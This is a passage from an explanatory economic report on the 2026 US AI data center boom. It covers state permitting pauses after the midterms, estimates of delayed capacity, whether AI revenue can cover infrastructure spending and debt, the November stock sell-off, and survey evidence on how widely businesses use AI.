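All three want a pause rather than a permanent ban. Thomas expects the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction to be less exposed. In Texas, Hinojosa's moratorium would exempt projects under construction, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026).

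Several percentages that circulated after the election measure how much planned data center capacity is in particular states, but they don't forecast how much the country will lose. Cleanview's 41 percent is the share in states where the current or incoming governor backs a pause. States where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans hold 37 percent, according to *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). Rystad's 77 percent covers every state that will have a Democratic governor in January, including those whose governors have no plans for a pause.

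### From capacity exposed to capacity lost

Most forecasters agree that data center openings planned for 2027 are fairly safe from delays. SemiAnalysis expects 33.8 gigawatts of capacity to open that year in the 20 largest state markets, and about three-quarters of it is already under construction. The Japanese bank Nomura considers 2028 more vulnerable to approval delays than 2027.

Estimates for 2028 differ much more. The Swiss bank UBS reportedly puts about 30 percent of that year's expected additions at risk. SemiAnalysis expected 62.2 gigawatts of US additions in 2028. Shortly before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that about 30 gigawatts of this (48 percent) would be in states with a pro-pause governor if pro-pause candidates won wherever they were running. If the less restrictive candidate won every race, the figure would be 5.7 gigawatts. These are estimates of how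 much capacity could be delayed. Barkin and colleagues stress that the actual delay depends on how long a pause lasts and which permits each project still needs.

Other analysts estimate how much capacity will fail to open on time, and their numbers are far lower. *AI数据中心踩刹车影响有限 美国建设节奏放缓但不转向* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, cites a research note that puts additions in 2027 and 2028 only 4 to 7 percent below its baseline. The site doesn't name the note's issuer, so its method is hard to check. Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 gigawatts. If all of that came out of the 72 gigawatts Rystad expects in 2027 and 2028, the shortfall would be about 4 percent.

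The loss of new capacity depends as much on the share of exposed projects that move elsewhere as on the share exposed, so a large exposure can lead to a small loss. Suppose 30 percent of the 2028 additions are exposed and developers move nine-tenths of that capacity to other states in time. The country then loses 3 percent of the additions. On SemiAnalysis's forecast, that means 18.7 gigawatts exposed and 1.9 lost. If developers can move only half, the loss rises to 15 percent, or 9.3 gigawatts.

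The anonymous note's analysts think that faster building in other states could fill more than 90 percent of the gap. CFi.CN's wording suggests that they mean the 4 to 7 percent gap, in which case the final loss would be less than 1 percent.

In July, after New York's announcement, the economist Allison Schrager argued in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will, so governments' apparent control over the technology is largely an illusion. She still expected restrictions on building them to slow economic growth.

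Her argument works well for New York, which had little data center construction to lose and many other states where developers could build, but it is weaker when Texas, Ohio and Georgia all pause at once. By Thomas's count, another 18 percent of planned capacity is in states where the winning candidate wants to change tax breaks or other rules, so a developer leaving Texas has fewer easy places to go.

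The low rate of delay under the local moratoria isn't good evidence that projects can move, either. Only 11 percent of the capacity in those areas faced delay. The other 89 percent is close to the nine-tenths assumption, but most of it stayed where it was because the moratoria didn't affect it. A statewide permit freeze is much harder to avoid, since moving to another county in the state doesn't help.

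Moving a project is easiest for hyperscalers, which often hold land in several places and can switch sites when one has problems. Moving is harder for a new developer with one site and one customer. Almost half of the US pipeline belongs to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg column that The Week summarized. A project that moves may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection. If it opens in 2029 instead of 2028, it counts as lost in a forecast for 2028 but not in one for 2030.

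Even after a large loss, the country might add more capacity in 2028 than in 2027. SemiAnalysis projected 38 gigawatts for 2027, and the 2028 additions would have to fall by about 24 gigawatts, or 39 percent, to drop below that. If the whole 30 percent that UBS reportedly considers at risk were lost, 43.5 gigawatts would still open, which is less than planned but more than in any earlier year.

That comparison depends on SemiAnalysis being right about what would have happened without the pauses, and its forecasts are high. It expects about 100 gigawatts in the United States over 2027 and 2028, compared with Rystad's 72. That 28-gigawatt difference is larger than most estimates of the election's effect. SemiAnalysis also expects the world to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, but Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thought only about 25 would be built. SemiAnalysis has stronger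 evidence for its 2027 forecast because it can point to buildings that are already standing, while its 2028 forecast relies much more on projects that haven't started.

### New data centers fill immediately

The rental market shows no sign that developers are building less because they lack customers. Cawley (2026) reports in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* that tenants take new capacity as soon as it is ready and that vacancies continue to shrink worldwide. Vincent (2026) reported in *Reports* that August research from the industry analysts Synergy Research, JLL and the Uptime Institute also found demand, construction and investment still accelerating. By mid-October, customers had signed nearly $1 trillion of binding data center leases in 2026, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

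Low vacancy is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how fast data centers are being built, because a shortage of new ones would also leave fewer empty. The leases are better evidence of the pace of building. A tenant that has signed a binding contract has to pay for the space, which gives the developer a reason to finish it and makes it easier to borrow, although November's market fall has made borrowing more expensive for the neoclouds. The leases don't show that ordinary companies have found good uses for AI, because hyperscalers and AI labs can fill a data center with training runs or reserve it for customers they hope to have later.

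According to EconoTimes, James Sullivan of JPMorgan said after the election that supply limits had also made existing capacity "significantly more valuable". In May, Rajan had expected something similar.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips could replace buildings as the main limit on compute in 2027 and 2028. If so, some delayed data centers would have stood partly empty anyway, and the slowdown would reduce compute by less than one would expect from the lost gigawatts. The Bloomberg column warned of the reverse, in which AI companies buy more chips than their powered buildings can hold. Every month of delay would then leave expensive chips in storage while newer ones reduced their value.

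## Can AI revenue pay for the data centers?

Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) turned negative at most US hyperscalers in 2026, according to a European Central Bank review cited in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Rajan's premise that AI spending needs rethinking is therefore reasonable. But a fast-growing company can run short of cash for years and still be making a good investment if its equipment earns back its cost before becoming obsolete.

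### Spending and revenue in 2026

Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026 contain evidence for both sides. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other companies, took in $30.71 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The division's operating income roughly tripled, from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion. But Alphabet's capital expenditure reached a record $51.4 billion that quarter, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

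Alphabet still made a profit of more than $26 billion, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect it to last. If a company pays $24 billion for chips that it expects to last six years, its cash falls by $24 billion straight away, but it deducts only $1 billion from its profit each quarter. Profits can look healthy for several years before anyone knows whether the chips were worth buying. If customers stop using the chips earlier than expected, the company has to write off the remaining cost at once.

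Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes. To meet its plan for the year, it would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least a fifth more than the third quarter's record. Its commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Commitments that large limit how quickly Alphabet could cut back.

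The AI labs started from much lower revenue. When Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American data centers, it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. Lenders arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. That revenue comes largely from companies building data centers, so it is evidence of their heavy spending but doesn't show that AI earns enough to cover it. Suppose a bank pays an AI lab $100, the lab pays a cloud company $60 for compute, and the cloud company spends $40 of that on chips. The three sellers report $200 of revenue in total, but only $100 came from outside the industry.

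The same caution applies to some of Google Cloud's growth. Anthropic has borrowed money to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's own AI chips. If cloud revenue includes payments like these, some of it comes from lenders who expect banks and insurers to buy a lot of AI later.

### Gartner's gap

In October, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, warned that AI companies might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030 if they kept spending at their current pace. According to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026), Gartner expected them to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

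Gartner calculated that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It forecast that at most $3.6 trillion in revenue from companies and consumers could be attributed to the data centers, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion. The gap is so large partly because many companies selling AI own few data centers, so Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own significant infrastructure.

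The $3.6 trillion is hard to reconcile with another part of the forecast. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion in total, with no more than 30 percent of it booked against the infrastructure. That is at most $1.3 trillion. The $3.6 trillion may include other income, such as rent for computing capacity. If it doesn't, the gap is more than $7 trillion.

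The 2030 cutoff may exaggerate the gap. A chip bought in the autumn of 2030 has only a few months to earn revenue before the cutoff, while the building around it might be useful for another 20 years. Gartner thinks owners could reach the 12 percent return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, so some of the missing revenue may come after 2030.

AI can also make money without anyone paying for it separately. Google's search revenue rose 12 percent, or nearly $7 billion, in the third quarter, and chief executive Sundar Pichai credited AI investment with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. A forecast of AI sales could easily miss this kind of revenue. But Gartner's list of costs leaves out electricity and staff. Unless Gartner has already subtracted them from revenue, owners need more than $8.5 trillion.

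Bain, a consulting firm, reached a similar estimate by a different method. Cooter (2026) reports in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* that, by Bain's calculation, if infrastructure spending climbs to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, customers would have to buy more than $6 trillion of AI services annually to cover it. That is more than $4 of sales for every $1 of infrastructure spending, which makes sense if software companies, labs and other sellers keep most of what customers pay and pass the rest on to data center owners.

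A modest slowdown in building wouldn't close a gap of this size. Gartner puts spending from 2025 through 2030 at $7.5 trillion, so each dollar spent requires about $1.13 of revenue. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would justify only about $3.2 trillion of spending. To close the gap, builders would have to cut spending by more than half without losing any revenue. Several forecasts put the construction delays at only a few percent.

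Gartner doesn't expect such a cut either. On November 13, after AI stocks had plunged, it forecast that global spending on AI infrastructure would rise 53 percent in 2027 to $2.4 trillion. That forecast counts more kinds of spending than the October one, so the totals aren't comparable.

### What the chips have to earn

How much a data center must earn depends heavily on how long its chips last. Suppose a company spends C on chips that last n years, and its investors want a return of r a year. To repay them by the time the chips retire, the chips must bring in this much each year after electricity and other running costs:

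yearly payment = C·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The value today of a payment that arrives in t years is the payment divided by (1 + r)^t. The formula gives the yearly payment that makes all n payments together worth C today.

Suppose $100 billion of chips last five years and investors require a 10 percent return. The chips then have to bring in about $26.4 billion a year. In the first year, $10 billion goes to the investors' return and $16.4 billion repays part of their money, leaving $83.6 billion to be repaid. Because the return is calculated on the remaining balance, more of each later payment goes toward reducing that balance, and the fifth payment clears it.

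Now suppose the building opens a year late, but newer chips still make its chips obsolete on the original date. When income starts, the company owes its investors $110 billion and has four years left to earn it. It now needs about $34.7 billion a year.

| $100 billion of chips at a 10% return | Income needed each year |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, opening on time | $26.4 billion for five years |
| Five-year life, opening a year late | $34.7 billion for four years |
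| Three-year life, opening on time | $40.2 billion for three years |
| Three-year life, opening a year late | $63.4 billion for two years |

Most of the increase in what the delayed chips must earn each year comes from their fixed retirement date. If they could still work for five full years, they would need to earn only $29 billion a year. The return that investors demand has a surprisingly small effect. At Gartner's 12 percent, chips that start on time and last five years need to earn $27.7 billion a year, which is $1.4 billion (before rounding) more than at 10 percent.

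Nobody knows yet how long current AI chips will earn good money. Faster graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, replace older ones every two or three years, and the value of used ones is still uncertain, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. A chip can still be worth something after three years, because a lab that wants the newest chips for training can use its old ones for inference, and customers who can't get new chips will rent old ones. But if new chips do the same work with much less electricity, the old ones eventually cost more to run than they bring in, and that could happen quickly once compute stops being scarce.

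The formula also gives a rough idea of how much Alphabet needs to earn on its spending. In the previous quarter, Alphabet had raised its spending plan for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to CFO Dive. If it spends $200 billion, with two-thirds going to equipment that lasts five years and one-third to buildings and power infrastructure that last 20, that one year's spending has to earn about $43 billion a year to return 10 percent.

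Google Cloud's operating income in the third quarter was equivalent to $44 billion a year, up by $30 billion from a year earlier. Operating income already subtracts depreciation, which the $43 billion also covers, so comparing the two makes Google look slightly worse than it is. At the same rate of growth, in about a year and a half the cloud business could add enough annual income to pay for the 2026 spending. But if Alphabet spends another $200 billion in 2027, it will need another $43 billion a year. Alphabet also uses some of this equipment for search and its own AI products, so Google Cloud doesn't have to pay for all of it. The target looks demanding but not absurd for Alphabet, which is one of the strongest data center builders.

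### Who lends the money

Alphabet can sell stock when it runs short, but the whole buildout needs far more money than the hyperscalers have. Van Nieuwerburgh projects in his Brookings paper that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, with another 118 gigawatts to follow. This would cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year, including early spending on the later projects. The country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms were all smaller relative to the economy.

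Much of the money now comes from outside investors through arrangements that separate the user of a data center from its owner. *Financing AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes a common one. A new company, often a joint venture, owns the data center. Investors provide some of the money and the company borrows the rest. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent repays the debt.

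Meta used this method for Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana. According to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*, Meta announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital in October 2025, using a separate company called Beignet Investor. The project's bond was worth $27 billion, and investors price it more like US government debt than a bet on AI, according to the property investment magazine PREA Quarterly (2026). They presumably expect Meta to pay its rent even if AI disappoints.

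Van Nieuwerburgh argues that these arrangements change the risk without eliminating it. A company that owns a single data center can have heavy debts while the hyperscaler that rents it reports very little debt. The lenders depend on a handful of tenants, timely delivery of power and chips, and the value of the equipment when a lease ends. *PREA Quarterly* adds that GPUs are losing value faster than their leases run out.

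A loss of confidence can reduce lending before anyone misses a payment. A long contract with an AI company makes a data center more valuable, so its owner can borrow more and build another. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a working paper, points out that if investors start to doubt that the contracts will last, they value the data centers less, so the owners can't borrow as much and build less. Losses could also surprise an insurer or pension fund that thinks it has spread its risks by owning technology stocks, infrastructure funds and private loans, because all of them may depend on demand for AI.

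### Why delay hurts neoclouds most

The table's calculation also applies to a neocloud with $10 billion of chips, at a tenth of the scale. If the chips last five years, the neocloud needs $2.64 billion a year when the data center opens on time and $3.47 billion a year when it opens a year late. A customer who has already agreed on a price won't offer to pay the extra $0.83 billion a year. During the year of delay, the neocloud owes interest while the chips earn nothing.

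A hyperscaler with the same chips and the same delay loses just as much money. But the planned income from those chips for a year, $2.64 billion, is about 6 percent of the cash Alphabet's operations brought in during one quarter. Alphabet can cover the loss with money from search ads, while a neocloud may have to ask its lenders for more time, and they may refuse. Rajan warned in May that debt could turn a fall in profit into a default, and neoclouds are the clearest example of that risk.

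Higher interest rates add to the problem. If investors demand 15 percent instead of 10, the chips in the $100 billion example have to earn $29.8 billion a year, even when they start on time. Laidley (2026) reports in *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* that a surge in the yields on CoreWeave's debt in October helped revive investors' fears about AI. Higher yields make CoreWeave's next loan more expensive, though they don't necessarily raise the interest it pays on existing debt.

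Delays do the most damage to neoclouds that have bought chips and are waiting for somewhere to plug them in. A neocloud that hasn't yet received its chips may be able to postpone delivery.

Gartner expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, though this could include takeovers as well as bankruptcies. It forecasts that spending on rented AI computing will rise from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover their investment before newer chips replace the current generation. In June Gartner sounded more hopeful, predicting that neoclouds would win 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. Both forecasts could be right if a few large neoclouds take nearly all of that 20 percent.

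### The market fall of November 5

On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent (EconoTimes, *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains*, 2026). US stocks lost roughly $3 trillion in value (Gioino, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, 2026). The chip companies AMD and Micron each fell about 15 percent during the day, and Nvidia fell almost 9 percent. CoreWeave was down about 12 percent, which left its shares close to their initial offering price from March 2025.

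The obvious explanation for the sell-off in AI stocks was the election. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) connected it to fears that a Democratic Congress would slow data center construction. In *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed to the votes for limits on data centers. David Sekera, a strategist at the investment research firm Morningstar, thought investors had panicked about new Democratic governors in the states with the most planned growth.

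Others thought the election had only accelerated an existing decline. George Boubouras of the Australian firm K2 Asset Management said the selloff had begun a few months earlier over high share prices and falling free cash flow, according to AsiaOne's *Analysts and investors react to AI market rout* (2026). Shane Oliver of AMP, also an Australian firm, suggested that the midterms might have triggered selling by investors who were already nervous.

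Stock prices before the election support them. On October 22, falling AI stocks gave the S&P 500 its worst day since July and pulled the Nasdaq down 2.6 percent, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Results from Alphabet and Amazon then dampened enthusiasm for the companies' data center spending. The Federal Reserve had also been raising interest rates since September, which makes borrowing more expensive and reduces what investors will pay for profits that are years away.

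On November 4, the first trading day after the vote, shares in the power company Vistra fell 14 percent and those in Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13 percent. Shares in some of the biggest technology companies rose. Rajan had predicted roughly this pattern in May, when he said an interruption in construction would hurt suppliers and benefit companies that already had compute.

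But shares in the big technology companies also fell on November 5, which is harder to explain by permits alone. Charu Chanana of Saxo, an investment bank, saw an element of panic and warned that selling can lead to more selling when investors have borrowed to buy stocks. The election probably explains the timing of the fall better than its size.

AI stocks fell again later in the month, when the election was no longer news. In the week of November 16, the Nasdaq lost 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, despite Nvidia's excellent results. Croucher attributes the drop partly to turmoil over the departure and return of Nvidia's chief executive, and partly to high interest rates and Anthropic's stock market debut, which tested how much investors would pay for an AI lab. ABC News reported that the pullback had eased by November 25. The later fall strengthens the case that investors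 were worried about more than permits, but it doesn't prove that the revenue won't arrive.

### The case for the builders

Rapid revenue growth is one reason for optimism. Google Cloud's growth rose from 82 percent in the second quarter to 103 percent in the third, which is unusual for a business of that size. Its profits grew even faster, so it wasn't growing simply by cutting prices. Anthropic's lenders looked reckless when they financed a company with less than $9 billion of annualized revenue, but its revenue then jumped, making their decision look much better. If demand keeps growing like this, a forecast such as Gartner's could turn out badly wrong.

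They also argue that the builders have too little capacity. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that demand still outpaced investment and that the industry was "working in a supply-constrained environment". When customers are waiting, a new data center can start earning as soon as it opens, and older chips keep their value longer. On this view, cutting construction would mean turning down profitable business. New data centers have been filling up immediately, but they can fill with labs' training runs as well as with work for paying customers.

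The largest builders can also afford to wait several years for AI to pay off, and they can spend less if they have to. Alphabet's revenue rose 25 percent in the third quarter, and its operating income rose 30 percent to $40.58 billion. Its net income fell, largely because its investments in other companies lost money after making gains a year earlier. The European Central Bank warns that a boom financed by debt could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders, but it accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, an investment firm, thinks slower spending would free up cash at the hyperscalers and make the boom last longer.

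The technology analyst Dan Ives called the stock market's fall in November a "panic driven sell-off" and advised against selling. Many of the stocks that fell hardest had risen sharply beforehand. Even after the losses of November 5, Micron was up nearly 140 percent for the year and AMD more than 90 percent. Investors may have decided that chip makers' shares had become too expensive without deciding that AI was a bad business.

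These are good reasons to expect the strongest hyperscalers to survive, and they make a permanent $4.9 trillion shortfall less likely. They are much less reassuring for companies that depend on borrowed money, because even rapid growth may come too late for them. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies built far more network capacity than customers needed. Demand eventually caught up, but many of those companies had already gone bankrupt.

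AI data centers would be harder to rescue in this way. A fiber-optic cable can sit unused for ten years and still carry traffic, and a data center's buildings and power connections could probably still be used after that long too. But most of the money goes into computing equipment, much of which would be obsolete by then.

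## How many companies use advanced AI in daily work?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and about one employee in six uses it every day. Far fewer companies have given whole tasks to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. Rajan's claim that mainstream companies are adopting AI slowly could refer to any of these three measures, and some support it better than others.

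### How many companies use any AI?

The best source for American businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million employers into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business answers once every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sample covers almost every kind of employer except farms. The headline rate gives every business equal weight, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 30,000.

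The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order then forced the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The new wording made little difference, with 24.2 percent saying yes in the next survey and 25 percent in the one ending November 1.

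The survey's main weakness is that only about 10 percent of businesses reply. About 117,000 responded last winter, enough to make random error small, but a large sample doesn't correct the bias if owners who reply differ from those who don't. Even among respondents, 10 or 11 percent didn't know in late 2025 whether their business used AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note.

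Large companies use AI much more than small ones. In Willison's average of the six surveys up to October 4, 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent in each size group below 50 employees. The figure for the large companies was about 30 percent in February. In finance, professional services and information, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms used AI last winter. If Rajan's bank is a big one, it had at least an even chance of using AI somewhere, whatever its chatbot was like.

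Companies have also adopted AI a little faster than they planned. Between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). At the start of November, more than 23 percent were using it.

Payment records give a much higher rate. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use its platform for spending, and counts a business as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent did in September 2026. Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but this measure includes unused subscriptions and leaves out heavy use of free chatbots. Ramp's customers may also be unusually keen on new software. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026),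 a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, introduces the result as more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad for a sample of one company's customers.

Executives report even higher rates. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. A later round, from May to July 2026, added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. American firms reported the most use and firms in Mexico and South Africa the least, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). The seven countries didn't include India, whose technology companies Rajan criticized in November.

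### Why the rates differ so much

Allen compares two American surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of businesses used AI, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that used it. Both figures could be accurate because the first is a share of businesses and the second is a share of workers.

Suppose a town has 100 companies. Ninety-five have 10 employees each and five have 500 each, for a total of 3,450 employees. American employment is distributed in roughly this way, with companies of fewer than 50 employees making up 95 percent of companies but employing only about 27 percent of workers.

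One researcher asks each of the town's 100 companies whether it used AI in the last two weeks, and 22 small companies and two large ones say yes. These 24 percent of companies employ 1,220 people, or 35 percent of the town's workers. A second researcher asks executives whether their company uses any of a long list of technologies, including machine learning and robots. This time, 48 small companies and four large ones say yes, which is 52 percent of companies, employing 72 percent of the workers.

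| Question put to the same 100 companies | Share of companies | Share of employees who work at them |
|---|---|---|
| Did you use AI in the last two weeks? | 24% | 35% |
| Do you use any technology on this list? | 52% | 72% |

Suppose also that 550 of the employees use AI every day and that two companies let an AI agent run a whole process. A journalist could then truthfully report that 72 percent of the town works at a company with AI, that 16 percent of employees use it daily, or that 2 percent of companies let it run a whole process.

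Allen thinks the real surveys differ mainly because of whom they sample and whether they count firms or workers. A later Census figure suggests the questions matter at least as much. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the Census rate at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's 18 percent and the Atlanta Fed's 78. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles. When it counted only text generation with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, its employment-weighted rate dropped to 54 percent, which accounts for another 24 points. The rest probably comes from who answered and how strictly they understood "use". Executives may also feel some pressure to say their company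 is keeping up.

The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked only about using AI "in producing goods or services". When the Bureau broadened the question to all business functions, the reported rate for manufacturers rose by 159 percent, presumably because many of them used AI in the office rather than on the production line. Most of the apparent growth in adoption between surveys from before and after the change is therefore due to the new wording.

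Because most people work for large companies, it is useful to weight Willison's October rates by each size group's share of American employment, which gives about 34 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the biggest companies use AI most and the top group puts a company with 300 employees together with one that has 300,000. In a Gallup poll of employees in the second quarter of 2026, 47 percent said their organization had adopted AI tools to improve its operations, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Between a third and a half of American employees therefore seem to work somewhere that uses AI.

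### How many employees use AI every day?

In August 2026, 16 percent of American employees used AI daily in their jobs, and 32 percent used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role, with choices from "daily" to "never". According to EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025), Gallup selects its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the country by age, sex, race, education and region. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 13 percent of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI daily. In mid-2025, Gallup had found that 8 percent did.

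The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64, includes the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request. In November 2025, 12 percent of workers had used it every day in the previous week, close to Gallup's result three months later. Surveys with different samples and questions rarely agree this closely, so the estimate of daily use is more trustworthy than most numbers about AI adoption.

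Many more employees use AI occasionally. In May 2026, 45.2 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3 percent of total work hours, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). If users work the same hours as everyone else, they spend about 14 percent of their time with it, or about five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. That average probably combines a minority who use it all day with many people who ask it a few questions. In the third quarter of 2024, 33 percent had used it for work, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (FRED, 2026).

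More than two-thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows three surveys of AI use at work in the United States. Two show use still rising toward 50 percent, while the third recently recorded a fall.

South Korean workers use AI about as widely as Americans do. In a survey there, 51.8 percent of workers used generative AI for work tasks, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Professionals, managers and office staff used it far more than service, sales and manual workers. This gap limits how high daily use could go even if every company were enthusiastic, because current AI can do much more for an analyst than for a roofer.

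Daily users also don't necessarily use AI for anything advanced. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up one email each morning is a daily user. American employees who use AI at work mostly use it for writing, editing and research. When the Census Bureau asked businesses what their workers did with generative AI, 85 percent mentioned writing or editing and 47 percent mentioned analyzing documents. A much older model could have done much of this work.

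### How many companies have handed over whole tasks?

The labs' newest models should matter most for agents, because a long task gives a weak model many chances to go wrong. The best recent survey on agents comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy, but not by employment.

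*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Since 36 percent of respondents worked at the larger organizations, the overall share was about 28 percent, ignoring weighting by country.

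McKinsey's figure is far too high for companies in general. Nearly nine in ten respondents to its survey said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function, compared with about two in ten American businesses in the Census survey at the time. McKinsey evidently reached organizations that were unusually large, unusually interested in AI or both. It also sells advice on using AI. An organization can also be "scaling" agents in one department while the rest of it works as before.

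Census data suggest that, as of last winter, at most about 2 percent of American businesses had used AI to replace more than a few tasks. Eighteen percent of firms used AI in a business function, and in 23 percent workers used it for their tasks, sometimes without a formal company decision. Among firms using AI, 66 percent used it only to help people with their tasks. The other 34 percent, or at most about 8 percent of all firms, also used it to replace tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71 percent replaced only a small number.

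The 2 percent figure is a rough upper limit for one winter. It counts every small shop, so it would be higher if weighted by employment. It is also nearly a year old, and agents change quickly. It predates most of the models that made the news in 2026. McKinsey's results for large companies suggest that the rate has risen since, but even if it had tripled by November, it would be only about 6 percent.

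Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of companies that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy and IT. It was least common in production, sourcing and distribution, where it would have to connect with machinery, suppliers and old record systems.

Usage logs avoid the problem of people exaggerating how much they use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) studies OpenAI's internal data on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its chatbot that organizations buy for their staff. The organizations that adopted it tended to be large and to invest heavily in intangible assets, which can include software, research and training. Six months after it arrived, people in many kinds of jobs used it, but some used it far more than others. These organizations had already chosen to pay OpenAI, so their staff probably use AI more than staff at a typical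 company.

None of these surveys directly measures how many companies use frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 6 percent of businesses in Ramp's data use platforms associated with open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Most companies that pay for AI therefore presumably buy it from firms that sell closed models, and several of those firms sell frontier models. But a company can pay for a frontier model and use it to summarize meetings. Advanced use of AI doesn't seem to be widespread, even though many paying companies have access to advanced models.

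### Broad but shallow

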